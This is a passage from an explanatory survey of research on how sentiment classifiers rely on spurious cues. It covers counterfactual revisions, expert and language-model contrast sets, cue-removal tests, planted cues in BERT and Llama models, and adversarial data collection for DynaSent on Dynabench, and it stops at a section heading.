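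Suppose, for example, that many film reviews comment on both the acting and the ending, and that the editors always rewrite the comment on the acting and leave "a moving ending" in place. That phrase then appears equally often with each label, as "horror" does, so a linear classifier learns to ignore it. Joshi and He prove that if the edited features carry too small a share of the total signal, the model can make larger errors on new data than it would have without the revised examples. The low agreement between Kaushik and colleagues' editors may have reduced this risk, because different people rewrote different parts of the reviews.

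Joshi and He tested the idea on natural language inference and question answering, not on sentiment. For inference, they sorted revised sentences by the type of edit and trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 revisions of one type. The table compares the results when all the revisions inserted words with the results from training on 1,400 ordinary examples.

| Edit in the test sentences | Trained on insertions | Trained on ordinary examples |
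|---|---|---|
| inserting words | 79.3 | 74.9 |
| replacing a few words | 67.8 | 75.2 |
| changing a negation | 55.0 | 69.3 |

Training on insertions improved accuracy on insertions but lowered it considerably on other types of edit. Training on a broader type, in which workers replaced whole phrases, lowered accuracy less. When Joshi and He mixed in more types of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed, accuracy on a second inference dataset rose. In question answering, training on word replacements helped with every type of edit they tested, so training on narrow edits is not always harmful.

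Revisions can also strengthen an existing correlation. In SNLI, sentences with a negation are mostly contradictions, and the revised data contained an even larger share of contradictions among such sentences. RoBERTa trained on the revised data scored 55.7% on sentences that contain a negation but are not contradictions, compared with 63.3% after ordinary training. People who need a quick way to reverse a meaning are likely to use "not", and a classifier trained on their revisions may then depend on it more.

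The evidence for sentiment classification is more favourable. In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) trained a more recent classifier on IMDB reviews plus the human revisions from Kaushik and colleagues. Adding the revisions raised accuracy from 84.6% to 88.2% on two-label SST and from 90.0% to 91.3% on Yelp. On tweets, accuracy rose by only half a point, about as much as results varied between training runs.

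Dixit and colleagues also had a machine revise the same reviews, aiming for more variety. Their system searched some eight million sentences from film and business reviews for passages with the opposite sentiment, then gave words from these passages to the language model GPT-3 as suggestions for editing the original. With these revisions, accuracy reached 90.8% on SST, 92.0% on Yelp and 78.1% on tweets, higher than with the human revisions on all three. The Yelp figure is less convincing than the others because the searched sentences included Yelp reviews. On the human-revised test reviews, however, accuracy was higher with the human revisions, at 88.5% against 86.4%.

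Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, found the same pattern with much looser rewrites. Their method keeps the main nouns of a sentence and has a language model trained on text of the opposite sentiment write a new sentence around them. Models trained on these rewrites did better than models trained on crowdworkers' revisions on most out-of-domain tests, but worse on tests that people had revised. Howard and colleagues think the human revisions may do better there because the training and test texts resemble each other. Both studies fit Joshi and He's argument that variety matters, and suggest that some of the improvement on revised reviews comes from models learning how editors write.

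### Contrast sets written by experts

Crowdworkers have no particular reason to look for edits that probe a classifier's weaknesses. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, argue that researchers who know a dataset well should write them instead. A contrast set consists of a test example and one or more small expert edits of it, most of which change the correct label. Unlike people who deliberately write examples against a live model, the experts work without consulting one, so that its particular quirks don't influence their edits.

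Three annotators spent about 70 hours writing new revisions of 588 IMDB reviews that Kaushik and colleagues had used, 488 of them from the test set. In one revision, a viewer who was "extremely tolerant" and felt "quite sick by the end" became "extremely amused" and felt "quite happy". Each IMDB contrast set contains only the original review and one edited version with the opposite label.

Gardner and colleagues report accuracy on the edited reviews and a stricter measure called consistency, which is the share of contrast sets in which the model labels every review correctly, including the original. Suppose a classifier labels both versions of the review above as negative. It gets the original right and the edited version wrong, so its accuracy on the pair is 50%, but the pair adds nothing to its consistency. A classifier that always answers "positive" has an accuracy of 50% on such pairs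 and a consistency of zero. One that guesses at random has a consistency of about 25%.

BERT, with the same set-up and training data as in Kaushik and colleagues' experiments, labelled 93.8% of the original reviews and 84.2% of the edited ones correctly. Its consistency, the share of pairs in which it labelled both versions correctly, was 77.8%, so it failed on 22.2% of pairs. A model that is wrong on 6.2% of originals and 15.8% of edits can fail on at most 22.0% of pairs, and only if the two groups of errors never fall on the same pair. BERT's failure rate matches that maximum apart from rounding or a small difference in the reviews counted. It therefore almost never got both versions of a review wrong, and in nearly all the failed pairs it gave both versions the same label, although their sentiment was opposite.

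A classifier would behave this way if it relied on text that the experts had left in place. It would also do so if it failed to interpret the edit correctly, so consistency alone doesn't prove reliance on an irrelevant cue.

People had no such trouble with the edits. Team members who had not written them labelled at least 100 reviews of each kind and scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edits. The experts' edits seem to have been harder for BERT than the crowdworkers' edits, on which it had scored 88.3% after training on 19,000 originals.

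Sentiment was one of the easier cases among the project's ten datasets. Performance fell by 9.6 points on IMDB, compared with 25.7 points on DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic. Gardner and colleagues conclude that existing models were already fairly good at what the IMDB dataset tests. They also stress that contrast sets can only give negative evidence. They can reveal a model's faults but can't show that it has none, because a model that handles one edit may still fail on others that nobody wrote.

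BERT is far smaller than current large language models, so these 2020 scores are weak evidence of how such models would do. Recent models may also have trained on the revised reviews, the contrast sets and IMDB itself.

### Sorting errors by phenomenon

An overall score on flipped reviews does not show whether sarcasm, negation or something else caused the errors. Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019), in *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification*, addressed this by starting from errors on ordinary text. They trained four classifiers, from a bag-of-words model to BERT, on six English datasets of news, tweets, other short posts, and hotel, film and product reviews. Then they collected the test sentences that all four got wrong.

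There were 1,113 such sentences. The researchers read them and judged that 277, about a quarter, were mislabeled in the original dataset. The remaining 836 became the test set. The classifiers may well have been right about the mislabeled sentences. Selecting examples that models get wrong also selects examples that annotators mislabeled, so people need to recheck the labels in such collections.

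Barnes and colleagues marked each sentence with every linguistic feature that might have caused the error. The table lists their counts for some of these features.

| Feature | Sentences | Example or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| no sentiment | 214 | "The president will hold a talk tomorrow." |
| mixed sentiment | 185 | "The plot was nice, but a little slow." |
| unusual spelling and hashtags | 180 | "It was awesoooome." |
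| a desirable element | 144 | "It had a pool." |
| idioms | 132 | "It's not my cup of tea." |
| negation | 97 | "It was not good." |
| world knowledge | 81 | "Adam Sandler is to Gary Cooper what a gnat is to a racehorse." |
| comparison | 68 | "It was better than the first hotel." |
| sarcasm or irony | 58 | "I love it when people yell at me first thing in the morning." |
| modality | 38 | "Still, I thought it could have been more." |

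The standard labels poorly fit the sentences in the two largest groups, and annotators found the mixed ones confusing as well. Nearly a third of the mixed sentences contain a clause with "but", and Barnes and colleagues think that splitting them at that clause would allow a correct classification.

Their analysis of negation is more informative about the classifiers' reliance on cues. They compared negated sentences that the classifiers labelled correctly with ones that were mislabelled. The average distance between the negation and the sentiment word was similar in the two groups, at 2.5 and 2.7 words. But in 80% of the correctly labelled sentences, the negation did not apply to the expression of sentiment, as in the invented example "The director, who is not famous, has made a superb film". This was true of only 25% of the mislabelled sentences. The classifiers seem to have learned to ignore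 most negations, which is the opposite fault to predicting a negative label whenever "not" appears.

To try out the test set, Barnes and colleagues compared BERT trained on 8,544 SST sentences with BERT trained on 155,019 labelled SST phrases. Socher and colleagues had collected the phrase labels to help models learn how words combine.

| Feature | Trained on sentences | Trained on phrases |
|---|---|---|
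| all 836 sentences | 23.0 | 31.1 |
| negation | 23.9 | 38.6 |
| amplifiers such as "really" | 13.9 | 31.9 |
| comparison | 11.7 | 13.3 |
| irony | 20.8 | 18.8 |

Part of the overall gain comes from how the test sentences were selected. The sentence-trained BERT was one of the four classifiers whose errors determined the selection, so its accuracy on the 361 sentences from SST is zero by design. The phrase-trained model was not one of the four. The differences between features are more informative. Phrase labels helped most with words that modify other words, and hardly at all with comparison or irony. On the ordinary SST test, the phrase-trained model was only two points ahead, at 55.1% against 53.0%, and that overall score does not show where it had improved.

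Collecting a classifier's errors on natural text yields few examples of rarer features, and most of those sentences contain several difficulties at once. CheckList, a testing method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, instead generates test cases using templates and models such as RoBERTa, which can suggest words to fill a gap in a sentence. For example, a tester could write the template "The [food] was not [good]" and fill the gaps to produce many short negated sentences with labels known in advance. Errors on these sentences are much easier to trace to negation than errors on a long review, but the sentences are far plainer than typical IMDB reviews.

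Small changes of this kind have little effect on whole reviews. In *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024) applied CheckList to IMDB reviews to find edits that would change a classifier's prediction, but only 2.6% of the edits did. Tests of a single ability therefore work better on short texts.

### Contrast sets written by language models

Expert edits are slow to produce, at roughly seven minutes per review for the IMDB contrast sets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked several large language models to write the edits instead. The prompt asked for minimal changes that would make a review more challenging while keeping its label the same, whereas the expert edits flip the label. The researchers chose to keep the label because nobody was going to check the results, and it seemed safer to assume that a label had stayed the same than that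 it had changed.

They tested the edited reviews on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, after fine-tuning it on IMDB:

| Who wrote the edits | Right label | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| experts | flips | 96.3 | 84.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | stays | 93.4 | 88.8 |
| GPT-4 | stays | 93.4 | 92.7 |
| GPT-4o | stays | 93.4 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | stays | 93.4 | 94.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | stays | 93.4 | 89.8 |
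| Llama 2 13B | stays | 93.4 | 84.8 |

The supposedly more challenging reviews from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were easier than the originals. Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede that such sets may be too easy to be useful. GPT-4o's edits of news articles for a topic classifier were also easier than the originals, but in natural language inference, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 80.6%. Perhaps GPT-4o tended to express a review's sentiment more clearly when told its label.

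The lower accuracy on Llama 2's edits does not make them better tests. Llama 2 rewrote the reviews much more heavily than GPT-4o did, and the researchers note elsewhere that it sometimes produced unrelated or low-quality text. If an edit accidentally changed the sentiment, DistilBERT could label it correctly and still be marked wrong.

In a separate experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues did ask for flipped labels, in order to explain DistilBERT's decisions. When GPT-4 rewrote IMDB reviews that DistilBERT had labelled correctly, the prediction changed in 97.2% or 99.6% of cases, depending on the prompt. In the reported scores for the expert edits, DistilBERT labelled the original correctly in 96.3% of pairs and both versions correctly in 81.6%, so it followed the flip in about 85% of the pairs where it had the original right. The prompts for GPT-4 did not ask for difficult edits, and nobody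 verified that the sentiment had really flipped. Still, the comparison suggests that a classifier can follow a language model's flips more easily than an expert's. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose that language models search broadly for the kinds of text on which a classifier fails, and that people then write examples that test those failures closely.

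## Testing whether a trained model relies on a cue

A classifier that gives the same label to both versions of a flipped review may rely on a cue that the editor left in place, or it may have misread the edit. To find out which, a researcher has to test one named cue at a time. Three claims about a cue are easy to run together, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
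| The cue correlates with a label in the data. | counts of texts with and without the cue, for each label |
| The model relies on the cue. | predictions for pairs of texts that differ only in the cue |
| This reliance causes errors on new text. | new texts that the model gets wrong with the cue and right without it |

Suppose that 80 of the 100 training reviews that mention Steven Seagal are negative. This correlation does not show whether a trained classifier relies on his name. To test that, a researcher takes 100 new reviews that mention him, replaces his name with that of an unknown actor, and finds that the classifier's average probability of a negative label falls from 0.62 to 0.55. The drop shows that the classifier relies on the name. Its prediction changes from wrong to right in four reviews and from right to wrong in six, so in this invented sample, relying on the name caused four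 errors and prevented six. On a website for Seagal's fans, where most reviews praise him, it would probably cause more errors than it prevented.

### Sorting the words that a classifier uses

Wang and Culotta sorted words that a classifier already relied on into genuine and spurious. They took the words with the largest weights in two bag-of-words classifiers, 366 from one trained on film reviews and 270 from one trained on reviews in Amazon's Kindle store. Two annotators marked 90 film words as spurious and 174 as genuine, and 119 Kindle words as spurious and 100 as genuine.

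Wang and Culotta extended these judgements to other words using the matched sentences described earlier, comparing the five words on either side of each target word. The closeness of the matches was at least as useful as the difference in their labels. In the model that sorted the film words, average closeness had a weight of 1.3 and the average difference in labels had a weight of 0.8. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the ranking scored 0.78 for film words and 0.66 for Kindle words. A model trained on the film words scored 0.70 on the Kindle words, slightly better than one trained on the Kindle words themselves. Many of the errors involved genuine words that were too rare to have good matches.

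Wang and Culotta then tested whether the spurious words caused errors. They divided test sentences into those in which a spurious word points to the wrong label, such as a negative sentence with "Spielberg", and those in which it points to the right one. They then removed words from the classifier one by one, starting with those most likely to be spurious. Performance on the first group rose by up to 20 points for film reviews and 30 for Kindle reviews. Performance on the second group fell by about 20 points for both kinds of review. The second group was larger, so performance on the two groups combined gradually declined.

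The spurious words therefore caused some errors, but they prevented more on text from the same source. Someone who wants the highest score on a static benchmark has no reason to remove them. Wang and Culotta did not test the reduced classifiers on reviews from another source, where removing the words could have a different effect.

### How words shift during fine-tuning

Networks such as RoBERTa represent each word as a long list of numbers rather than a single weight that can be sorted, and words that people use in similar ways tend to have similar lists. Fine-tuning changes these lists. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) entered single words into RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning and looked up which other words had the most similar lists.

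In the main experiment, the researchers planted a correlation in a sample of two-label Amazon reviews by removing every negative training review that contained "book" and every positive one that contained "movie". They also examined a naturally occurring correlation in two-label SST, where 92% of the texts containing "Spielberg" are positive.

| Word | Some nearest neighbours before | Some nearest neighbours after |
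|---|---|---|
| "movie" (planted, negative) | film, music, picture | flawed, disappointing, wasted |
| "book" (planted, positive) | store, library, material | perfect, remarkable, amazingly |
| "Spielberg" (not planted) | spiegel, rosenberg, goldberg | exquisite, remarkable, important |

To put a number on the shift, Chew and colleagues took each word's 100 nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning. They had a reference classifier, trained on unfiltered reviews, estimate how positive each neighbour was:

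spurious score = average of |P(positive | neighbour before) − P(positive | neighbour after)|

For "movie", the average difference was 67.4 percentage points after training on the filtered reviews and 0.09 after training on unfiltered ones. For "film", which the filtering had not tied to either label, it was 0.03 in both cases.

Chew and colleagues measured the shift in each word's representation with the word on its own, so the shift doesn't establish that a classifier relies on the word in a review, where there is context. For the planted words, they also measured accuracy. The classifier trained on filtered reviews was right on 95.7% of test reviews with the same planted correlation, but on only 53.3% of ordinary reviews that contained "book" or "movie", which is about as good as guessing. A classifier trained on unfiltered reviews was right on 95.6% of the same ordinary reviews, so the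 reviews themselves were not hard to classify. However, the fall in accuracy may not be due to "book" and "movie" alone. Filtering also removes complaints about books in general, so words such as "author" and "chapter" probably became signs of praise too.

Penalising large changes to RoBERTa's parameters during fine-tuning raised accuracy on the ordinary reviews from 53.3% to 91.3%. It lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points on the reviews with the planted correlation. This fits Chew and colleagues' view that the shifts in meaning lead to the errors, though the penalty also restricts everything else the model might learn.

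The evidence on "Spielberg" is weaker because it consists only of the change in neighbours, with no test of whether swapping the name changes a prediction. Chew and colleagues also used their score to search for spurious words that nobody had planted. Human annotators agreed that 6 of the top 10 words in SST, and about half of the top 50, were spurious. The confirmed words included "not", which is relevant to sentiment but not enough to determine it. Chew and colleagues mention masking detected words as an option for practitioners, but masking "not" would be a mistake.

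### Editing a cue out of a review

A more direct test is to remove the cue from a text, keep the label the same, and measure how much the prediction changes. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated both this test and the search for cues.

In the first step of the procedure, the language model GPT-4o reads small batches of training texts without labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. One pattern for IMDB returns true if a review contains "stupid", "crap", "sucks" or "terrible".

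The next step tests each pattern for association with a label, using an odds ratio. Suppose that 230 of 1,000 negative reviews and 43 of 1,000 positive reviews contain one of those four words. The odds of finding one are 230 to 770 in negative reviews and 43 to 957 in positive ones:

odds ratio = (230 / 770) / (43 / 957) ≈ 6.6

An odds ratio of 1 means no association. These invented counts give an odds ratio close to the 6.67 that Ravuru and Srivastava report for this pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava keep a pattern only if its odds ratio is at least 1.5, the association is statistically significant after correcting for the number of patterns, and both results hold in a separate portion of the data.

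They then screen for reliance on the cue using texts where the cue and the label disagree, such as positive reviews that contain "terrible". If the classifier labels these negative more often than it does positive reviews without the word, they test the pattern further. The screen can't prove that the classifier relies on the cue, because a positive review that contains "terrible" may also contain other complaints.

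For the final test, GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the cue while preserving the label. The code for the pattern confirms that the cue is gone, and a second language model judges the new text's label without knowing what it should be. The classifier processes both versions, and the measure of reliance is

Δp = P(cue's label | edited text) − P(cue's label | original text)

Ravuru and Srivastava call a cue exploited if the average Δp is below −3 percentage points and the change is statistically significant.

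In natural language inference, the procedure found cues that earlier researchers had identified. BERT relied on nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Removing one form of word overlap between the two sentences lowered the probability of "follows from" by 15 points. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, about 10, required "always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence and "never", "none" or "no" in the second. The test did not detect reliance on it in either model. A strong correlation in the data thus did not guarantee measurable reliance, though the test had only 27 edited examples of this pattern and could have missed a moderate effect.

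The results for sentiment, with BERT as the classifier, were quite different:

| | Two-label SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Cues selected for their association with a label | 10 | 10 |
| Mean odds ratio | 4.94 | 5.14 |
| Cues with enough examples to test by editing | 5 | 8 |
| Mean Δp, in percentage points | −0.26 | −0.67 |
| Cues exploited | 0 | 0 |

Ravuru and Srivastava also tried to reduce BERT's dependence on the eight IMDB cues. One method retrains only the final layer, on data in which each cue is equally common with both labels. Accuracy on IMDB fell from 92.1% to 91.9%. Outside IMDB, it rose by about one point on SST but fell by about one point on Yelp and four on tweets. Another method raised accuracy by about one point on tweets and less than half a point on Yelp.

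The null result does not show that sentiment classifiers have learned to ignore these cues, although Ravuru and Srivastava suggest at one point that they have. GPT-4o was instructed to find patterns that are not essential to the task, but nearly all the selected cues were lists of sentiment words such as "excellent", "superb" and "awful". As Ravuru and Srivastava explain, such words correlate with the label because they express the sentiment that the label records. When an editor removes "terrible" from a negative review but has to keep the review negative, the rest of the complaint remains.

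A classifier that relies entirely on counting sentiment words could still pass this test. For example, a bag-of-words classifier might add 1 to a review's negative score s for each negative word, then convert s into a probability with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−s). It would give a review with five negative words a 99.3% probability of being negative. After an edit that removes one of those words, the probability would be 98.2%. This change of 1.1 points is well below the 3-point threshold.

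The choice of texts may also have made an effect harder to find. In the inference experiments, Ravuru and Srivastava edited examples whose label agreed with the cue. If they did the same for sentiment, they never edited the reviews in which the cue might have caused errors. All eight IMDB cues had passed the earlier screen, so BERT predicted the cue's label unusually often when the true label was the opposite. The cues may have caused these errors, or the reviews may have been mixed and hard to classify for other reasons.

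The sentiment experiment used one model and one training run, while the inference results came from two models with three runs each. A human reviewer checked 100 of the edited texts, none of them sentiment examples. The selected patterns did not include directors' names, genres or other irrelevant cues. The test also kept each review's sentiment and most of its wording, so it could not show whether BERT handles "not great" or "supposed to be fantastic" correctly. The finding that BERT exploited 0 of 13 cues is therefore weak evidence on whether it relies on irrelevant cues or misreads such phrases.

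### Planted cues in larger language models

Researchers who plant a cue know that it is irrelevant and can control how strongly it predicts the label. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) planted several cues in Yelp reviews rated from one to five stars and fine-tuned BERT and three Llama models on the modified reviews. In the simplest case, they inserted "honestly" into none of the one-star training reviews, all of the five-star reviews, and 25%, 50% and 75% of the two-, three- and four-star reviews, respectively. One test set had the same pattern, and another reversed it, with "honestly" in every one-star review and no five-star review.

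Zhou and colleagues also tested less obvious cues. They replaced "honestly" with a random choice from 15 similar phrases, or added a sentence that placed the reviewer in a country for high ratings and a city for low ones. The places in the test reviews never appeared in training, so a model had to learn the category rather than memorise names. The researchers also had Llama 2 70B rewrite reviews in a formal or casual style. Each table cell gives macro F1 on the test that keeps the training pattern, then on the test that reverses it.

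| Planted cue | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "honestly" | 62.5 / 31.4 | 51.4 / 47.2 | 72.3 / 16.1 | 55.5 / 45.6 |
| phrases like "honestly" | 63.4 / 43.1 | 55.8 / 49.9 | 43.9 / 29.7 | 70.1 / 69.1 |
| country or city | 65.2 / 31.8 | 45.9 / 41.6 | 43.1 / 36.2 | 68.9 / 67.1 |
| formal or casual style | 61.2 / 39.7 | 64.8 / 61.8 | 51.7 / 41.7 | 64.6 / 39.5 |

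Every score was lower on the reversed test. The Llama models usually lost less than BERT, but Llama 3 8B, which almost ignored the country or city, lost 25 points when the style was reversed. Larger models did not reliably do better. Llama 2 13B had the largest drop, 56 points for "honestly", but it was not statistically significant, presumably because the model's results varied a lot between runs. The style results are somewhat less certain because, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, rewriting a lukewarm review can change the rating it deserves.

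Another experiment used a cue that resembles something real reviewers do. The models had to predict a beer's rating for palate, and each palate review in the training data came with an aroma review that had the same rating. When the test data broke that link, macro F1 fell from 90.5 to 69.4 for BERT and from 66.7 to 44.1 for Llama 3 8B, but only from 79.7 to 77.2 for Llama 2 7B. The models had used genuine expressions of sentiment, but about aroma instead of palate.

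These correlations are much stronger than most accidental ones. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, tested a much rarer cue. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on two-sentence extracts from IMDB reviews. In about 0.3% of the training extracts, they replaced an actor's name with one of two others, using one only in positive extracts and the other only in negative ones. They then inserted both names into test extracts. The table gives the model's accuracy.

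| Name in the extract | Positive extracts | Negative extracts |
|---|---|---|
| actor planted in positive training extracts | 96.8 | 33.4 |
| original actor | 84.1 | 69.9 |
| actor planted in negative training extracts | 54.3 | 87.4 |

When the name contradicted the sentiment, accuracy fell by 33 points on average. Because the extracts differ only in the name, this drop shows that reliance on the name caused the errors. With planted names in 1% of the training extracts, GPT-2 mislabelled every extract with a contradicting name. Accuracy still fell by 4 points when each name was in 0.1% of the training extracts and matched its usual label only 80% of the time. The effects would probably be smaller in whole reviews, since two-sentence extracts contain little else to outweigh a name.

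Eshuijs and colleagues also traced the effect inside the network. They ran GPT-2 on the same extract with a planted name and with a random one, then copied the internal values of individual components from one run to the other. Much of the difference came from a few attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the point where the model makes its prediction. On positive extracts, the name planted in negative reviews lowered accuracy by 19.5 points compared with a random name. When the researchers kept the random name in the text and copied only the values along the path through these heads, accuracy fell by 11 points.

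All of these models were fine-tuned, and the results may not carry over to prompted models. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) describes how a prompted model can still pick up cues from worked examples in the prompt, such as words or topics that accompany one label. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) reports that large language models also tend to use spurious correlations. It gives an example from natural language inference, in which a model wrongly concluded that one sentence followed from another because the wording matched.

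The name swap would also work for prompted sentiment classification. A researcher could mention one actor only in the positive worked examples, then change the name in the review to be labelled. If the prediction changed only when the prompt included those examples, the model would have learned the cue from the prompt. If it also changed without any worked examples, the association would have to come from earlier training.

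## How people write examples to fool a sentiment model

In adversarial data collection, researchers gather examples that a given model, called the target model, gets wrong and people get right, usually by having people try to fool the model. A writer can try sarcasm, then an odd comparison, then a sentence about the weather, and keep whatever produces a wrong prediction without knowing why it worked. Researchers therefore don't need to suspect a particular weakness in advance, as they would to test whether a classifier relies on an actor's name.

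Other methods also produce difficult examples, but they use people and models differently:

| Method | Source of the text | Role of the model | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial data collection | usually people, who write or edit texts | writers see its predictions and try to cause an error | other people read the text |
| automatic word substitution | a program that swaps words or characters in existing texts | the program keeps swaps that change the prediction | usually the original label, on the assumption that it still fits |
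| filtering | an existing dataset | researchers discard the examples it finds easy | usually the existing label |
| minimal edits | people, who change existing texts slightly | usually none during writing | the editor, sometimes with a check by others |

Word substitution takes little effort, and changing one character can alter a text classifier's prediction. But a program can make only the kinds of change its designer built in, while a person can invent new ones. Filtering adds no new text. The contrast sets described earlier are an example of minimal edits.

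A collection of model errors tends to include mislabelled texts, as Barnes and colleagues found. Adversarial data collection therefore normally has a second group of people label each example without trying to fool the model.

### From Build It Break It to Dynabench

In 2017, Allyson Ettinger and colleagues organised Build It Break It, a shared task in which some teams built language systems, including sentiment classifiers, and others wrote examples to make them fail.

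In Adversarial NLI (2020), Yixin Nie and colleagues ran the contest in repeated rounds for natural language inference. In each round, crowdworkers read a passage and wrote a sentence they hoped the target model would misjudge. The researchers then trained a stronger model on the collected examples and used it as the next target. The first target was a single BERT model, and the later ones were groups of RoBERTa models. By the later rounds, fewer than one in ten attempts led to a verified error.

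"Beat the AI", a question-answering project from the same year, found that stronger target models also slowed the writers down. People did worse on the resulting questions too, so some of the extra difficulty was not specific to models.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a web platform that Facebook AI Research built with several universities to run such rounds for many tasks. It began with natural language inference, question answering, sentiment classification and hate speech detection. A person enters an example and immediately sees the model's probability for each label. They can also see which words contributed most to the prediction and can explain why the model may have been fooled. Other people then check the example.

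Kiela and colleagues argue that if people will depend on a system, its worst cases matter more than its average performance on a fixed dataset. They expect the collected errors to help train better models, which would then make better targets. They acknowledge that examples written against one model may be too closely matched to that model's weaknesses, so they used two models with different designs as targets in their fourth round of natural language inference. They also expect that expert linguists will become essential as crowdworkers find it harder to cause errors.

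DynaSent follows the design of Adversarial NLI, but only the second of its two rounds contains sentences written to fool a model, and they all target a single model.

### Round 1: a model searches through Yelp reviews

Potts and colleagues worried that people paid to invent sentences would repeat themselves, so they began with sentences that reviewers had written for their own purposes and used a classifier to search for difficult ones.

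This was Model 0, the RoBERTa classifier whose Yelp and SST scores appeared earlier. Its five training datasets contained about 3.8 million labelled texts, 78% of them from Amazon. Potts and colleagues ran the classifier on sentences from a collection of about eight million Yelp reviews. For half of their sample, they chose sentences where the prediction conflicted with the review's rating, meaning that Model 0 had labelled a sentence from a one-star review as positive or one from a five-star review as negative.

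A clash between the model's prediction and a review's star rating only suggests that the model is wrong, because negative reviews can contain positive sentences. The copy of the dataset hosted on Hugging Face includes "Roto-Rooter is always good when you need someone right away", from a one-star review of the plumbing company. Model 0 gave the sentence a 75% probability of being positive, and all five people who labelled it agreed that it was positive, so the model was right despite the rating.

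### How five workers labelled each sentence

Potts and colleagues therefore ignored the star rating when assigning labels and asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to read each sentence on its own. A task consisted of ten sentences and paid 25 cents. The workers chose among four labels:

| Label | When to choose it | Example from the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| positive | the sentence conveys something about the author's positive evaluation | "I asked for my steak medium-rare, and they delivered this perfectly!" |
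| negative | the sentence conveys something about the author's negative evaluation | "The screen on this device is a little too bright." |
| no sentiment | the sentence conveys nothing about the author's positive or negative sentiment | "The book is 972 pages long." |
| mixed | the sentence conveys both, with no clear overall sentiment | "The waiting room is drab but the examination rooms are cheery enough." |

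The dataset calls the third label neutral. Under these definitions, a sentence with both praise and criticism is not always mixed. In an example from the instructions, a restaurant has delicious food but service so bad that it is not worth a visit. The example is labeled negative because the complaint outweighs the praise. The labels also refer to the author's sentiment, so a sentence that only reports someone else's enthusiasm should not count as positive.

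Round 1 had 1,978 workers. After each batch of 3,000 to 5,000 sentences, Potts and colleagues measured how often each worker disagreed with the majority. They removed those who disagreed more than 80% of the time and collected new labels for the affected sentences. That threshold is lenient, since a worker who picked one of the four labels at random would disagree with a clear majority only about 75% of the time. But the researchers also ranked workers by agreement and kept only the responses from the highest-ranked workers. Across both rounds, they collected 808,289 responses and kept 608,170, exactly five for each of the 121,634 sentences.

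Potts and colleagues judged that this selection greatly improved the labels, but they concede that it could introduce a bias. The procedure removes workers who often disagree, whether they are careless or interpret sentences differently.

A sentence's majority label is the one that at least three of the five workers chose. The Round 1 fooling rate, 47%, is the share of sentences whose majority label was positive, negative or neutral and differed from Model 0's prediction. The total includes sentences with a mixed majority or no majority, which could not count as fooling Model 0. Without them, Model 0 was wrong on roughly 54% of the sentences.

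Potts and colleagues kept the minority responses in the training data. They included one copy of a sentence for each positive or negative response, and two copies for each mixed response, one labeled positive and one negative. "Good food nasty attitude by hostesses" received three mixed responses and two negative ones, so it became three positive and five negative training examples. Models trained this way did slightly but consistently better than models trained on majority labels, which suggests that the disagreements carry information about the sentences.

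### Round 2: workers write against a live model

Potts and colleagues next trained a new RoBERTa classifier, Model 1, from the original RoBERTa parameters. They combined the earlier review data with the Round 1 sentences, repeated so that they made up about half of the training examples. They also reduced the Yelp and Amazon data and kept only one-, three- and five-star reviews, to limit ambiguous texts. Model 1 classified Round 1 sentences much better than Model 0 had, and became the target for Round 2.

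On Dynabench, a worker gets a target label, such as negative, and tries to write a sentence that other people would call negative but that Model 1 labels positive or neutral. In the main version of the task, the worker also sees a prompt sentence from a Yelp review not used in Round 1 and may edit it. In one example from the instructions, "The team did a great job" becomes "The host did a great job of making me feel unwanted". The new sentence keeps "great job", but the rest of it makes the sarcasm clear.

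After each attempt, the worker saw Model 1's prediction. Workers had up to ten attempts and needed two on average before claiming success. If the prediction was wrong, the worker had to confirm that the sentence had the intended sentiment. Workers earned 30 cents whether or not they succeeded, and another 30 cents if five separate labellers later confirmed that the sentence had fooled the model. Without that check, a worker could have earned the bonus by declaring a plainly positive sentence negative.

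Workers had to live in the United States, have at least 1,000 approved tasks, and pass a short quiz. In one question, they had to decide whether "That was awful!" meets the goal if the worker is supposed to write a positive sentence and the model predicts negative. It does not, because the model's prediction is correct.

The fooling rate fell from 47% to about 19%, and Potts and colleagues give three reasons. Model 1 was hard to fool, so many workers used up their attempts without succeeding, and the dataset keeps the sentences they entered. Some workers misunderstood the task and entered sentences that the model handled correctly. Others wrote sentences with mixed sentiment. Model 1 had no label for mixed sentiment, so it always got these sentences wrong, but they did not count as successes. Mixed sentences make up 18% of the Round 2 training set, compared with 4% in Round 1.

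The two rates do not measure how much better Model 1 was than Model 0, because the two rounds collected sentences differently. In Round 1, a program could choose among the sentences of eight million reviews, and it picked half the sample from those the model was likely to get wrong. In Round 2, a person had ten attempts to fool the model.

The low fooling rate also means that most of the Round 2 training data is not adversarial in effect. Potts and colleagues printed ten random sentences from it, including "The menu was appealing" and "I want to share a horrible experience here". Model 1's prediction matched the majority label for nine of them, and the tenth was mixed.

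### Why workers edited a sentence instead of inventing one

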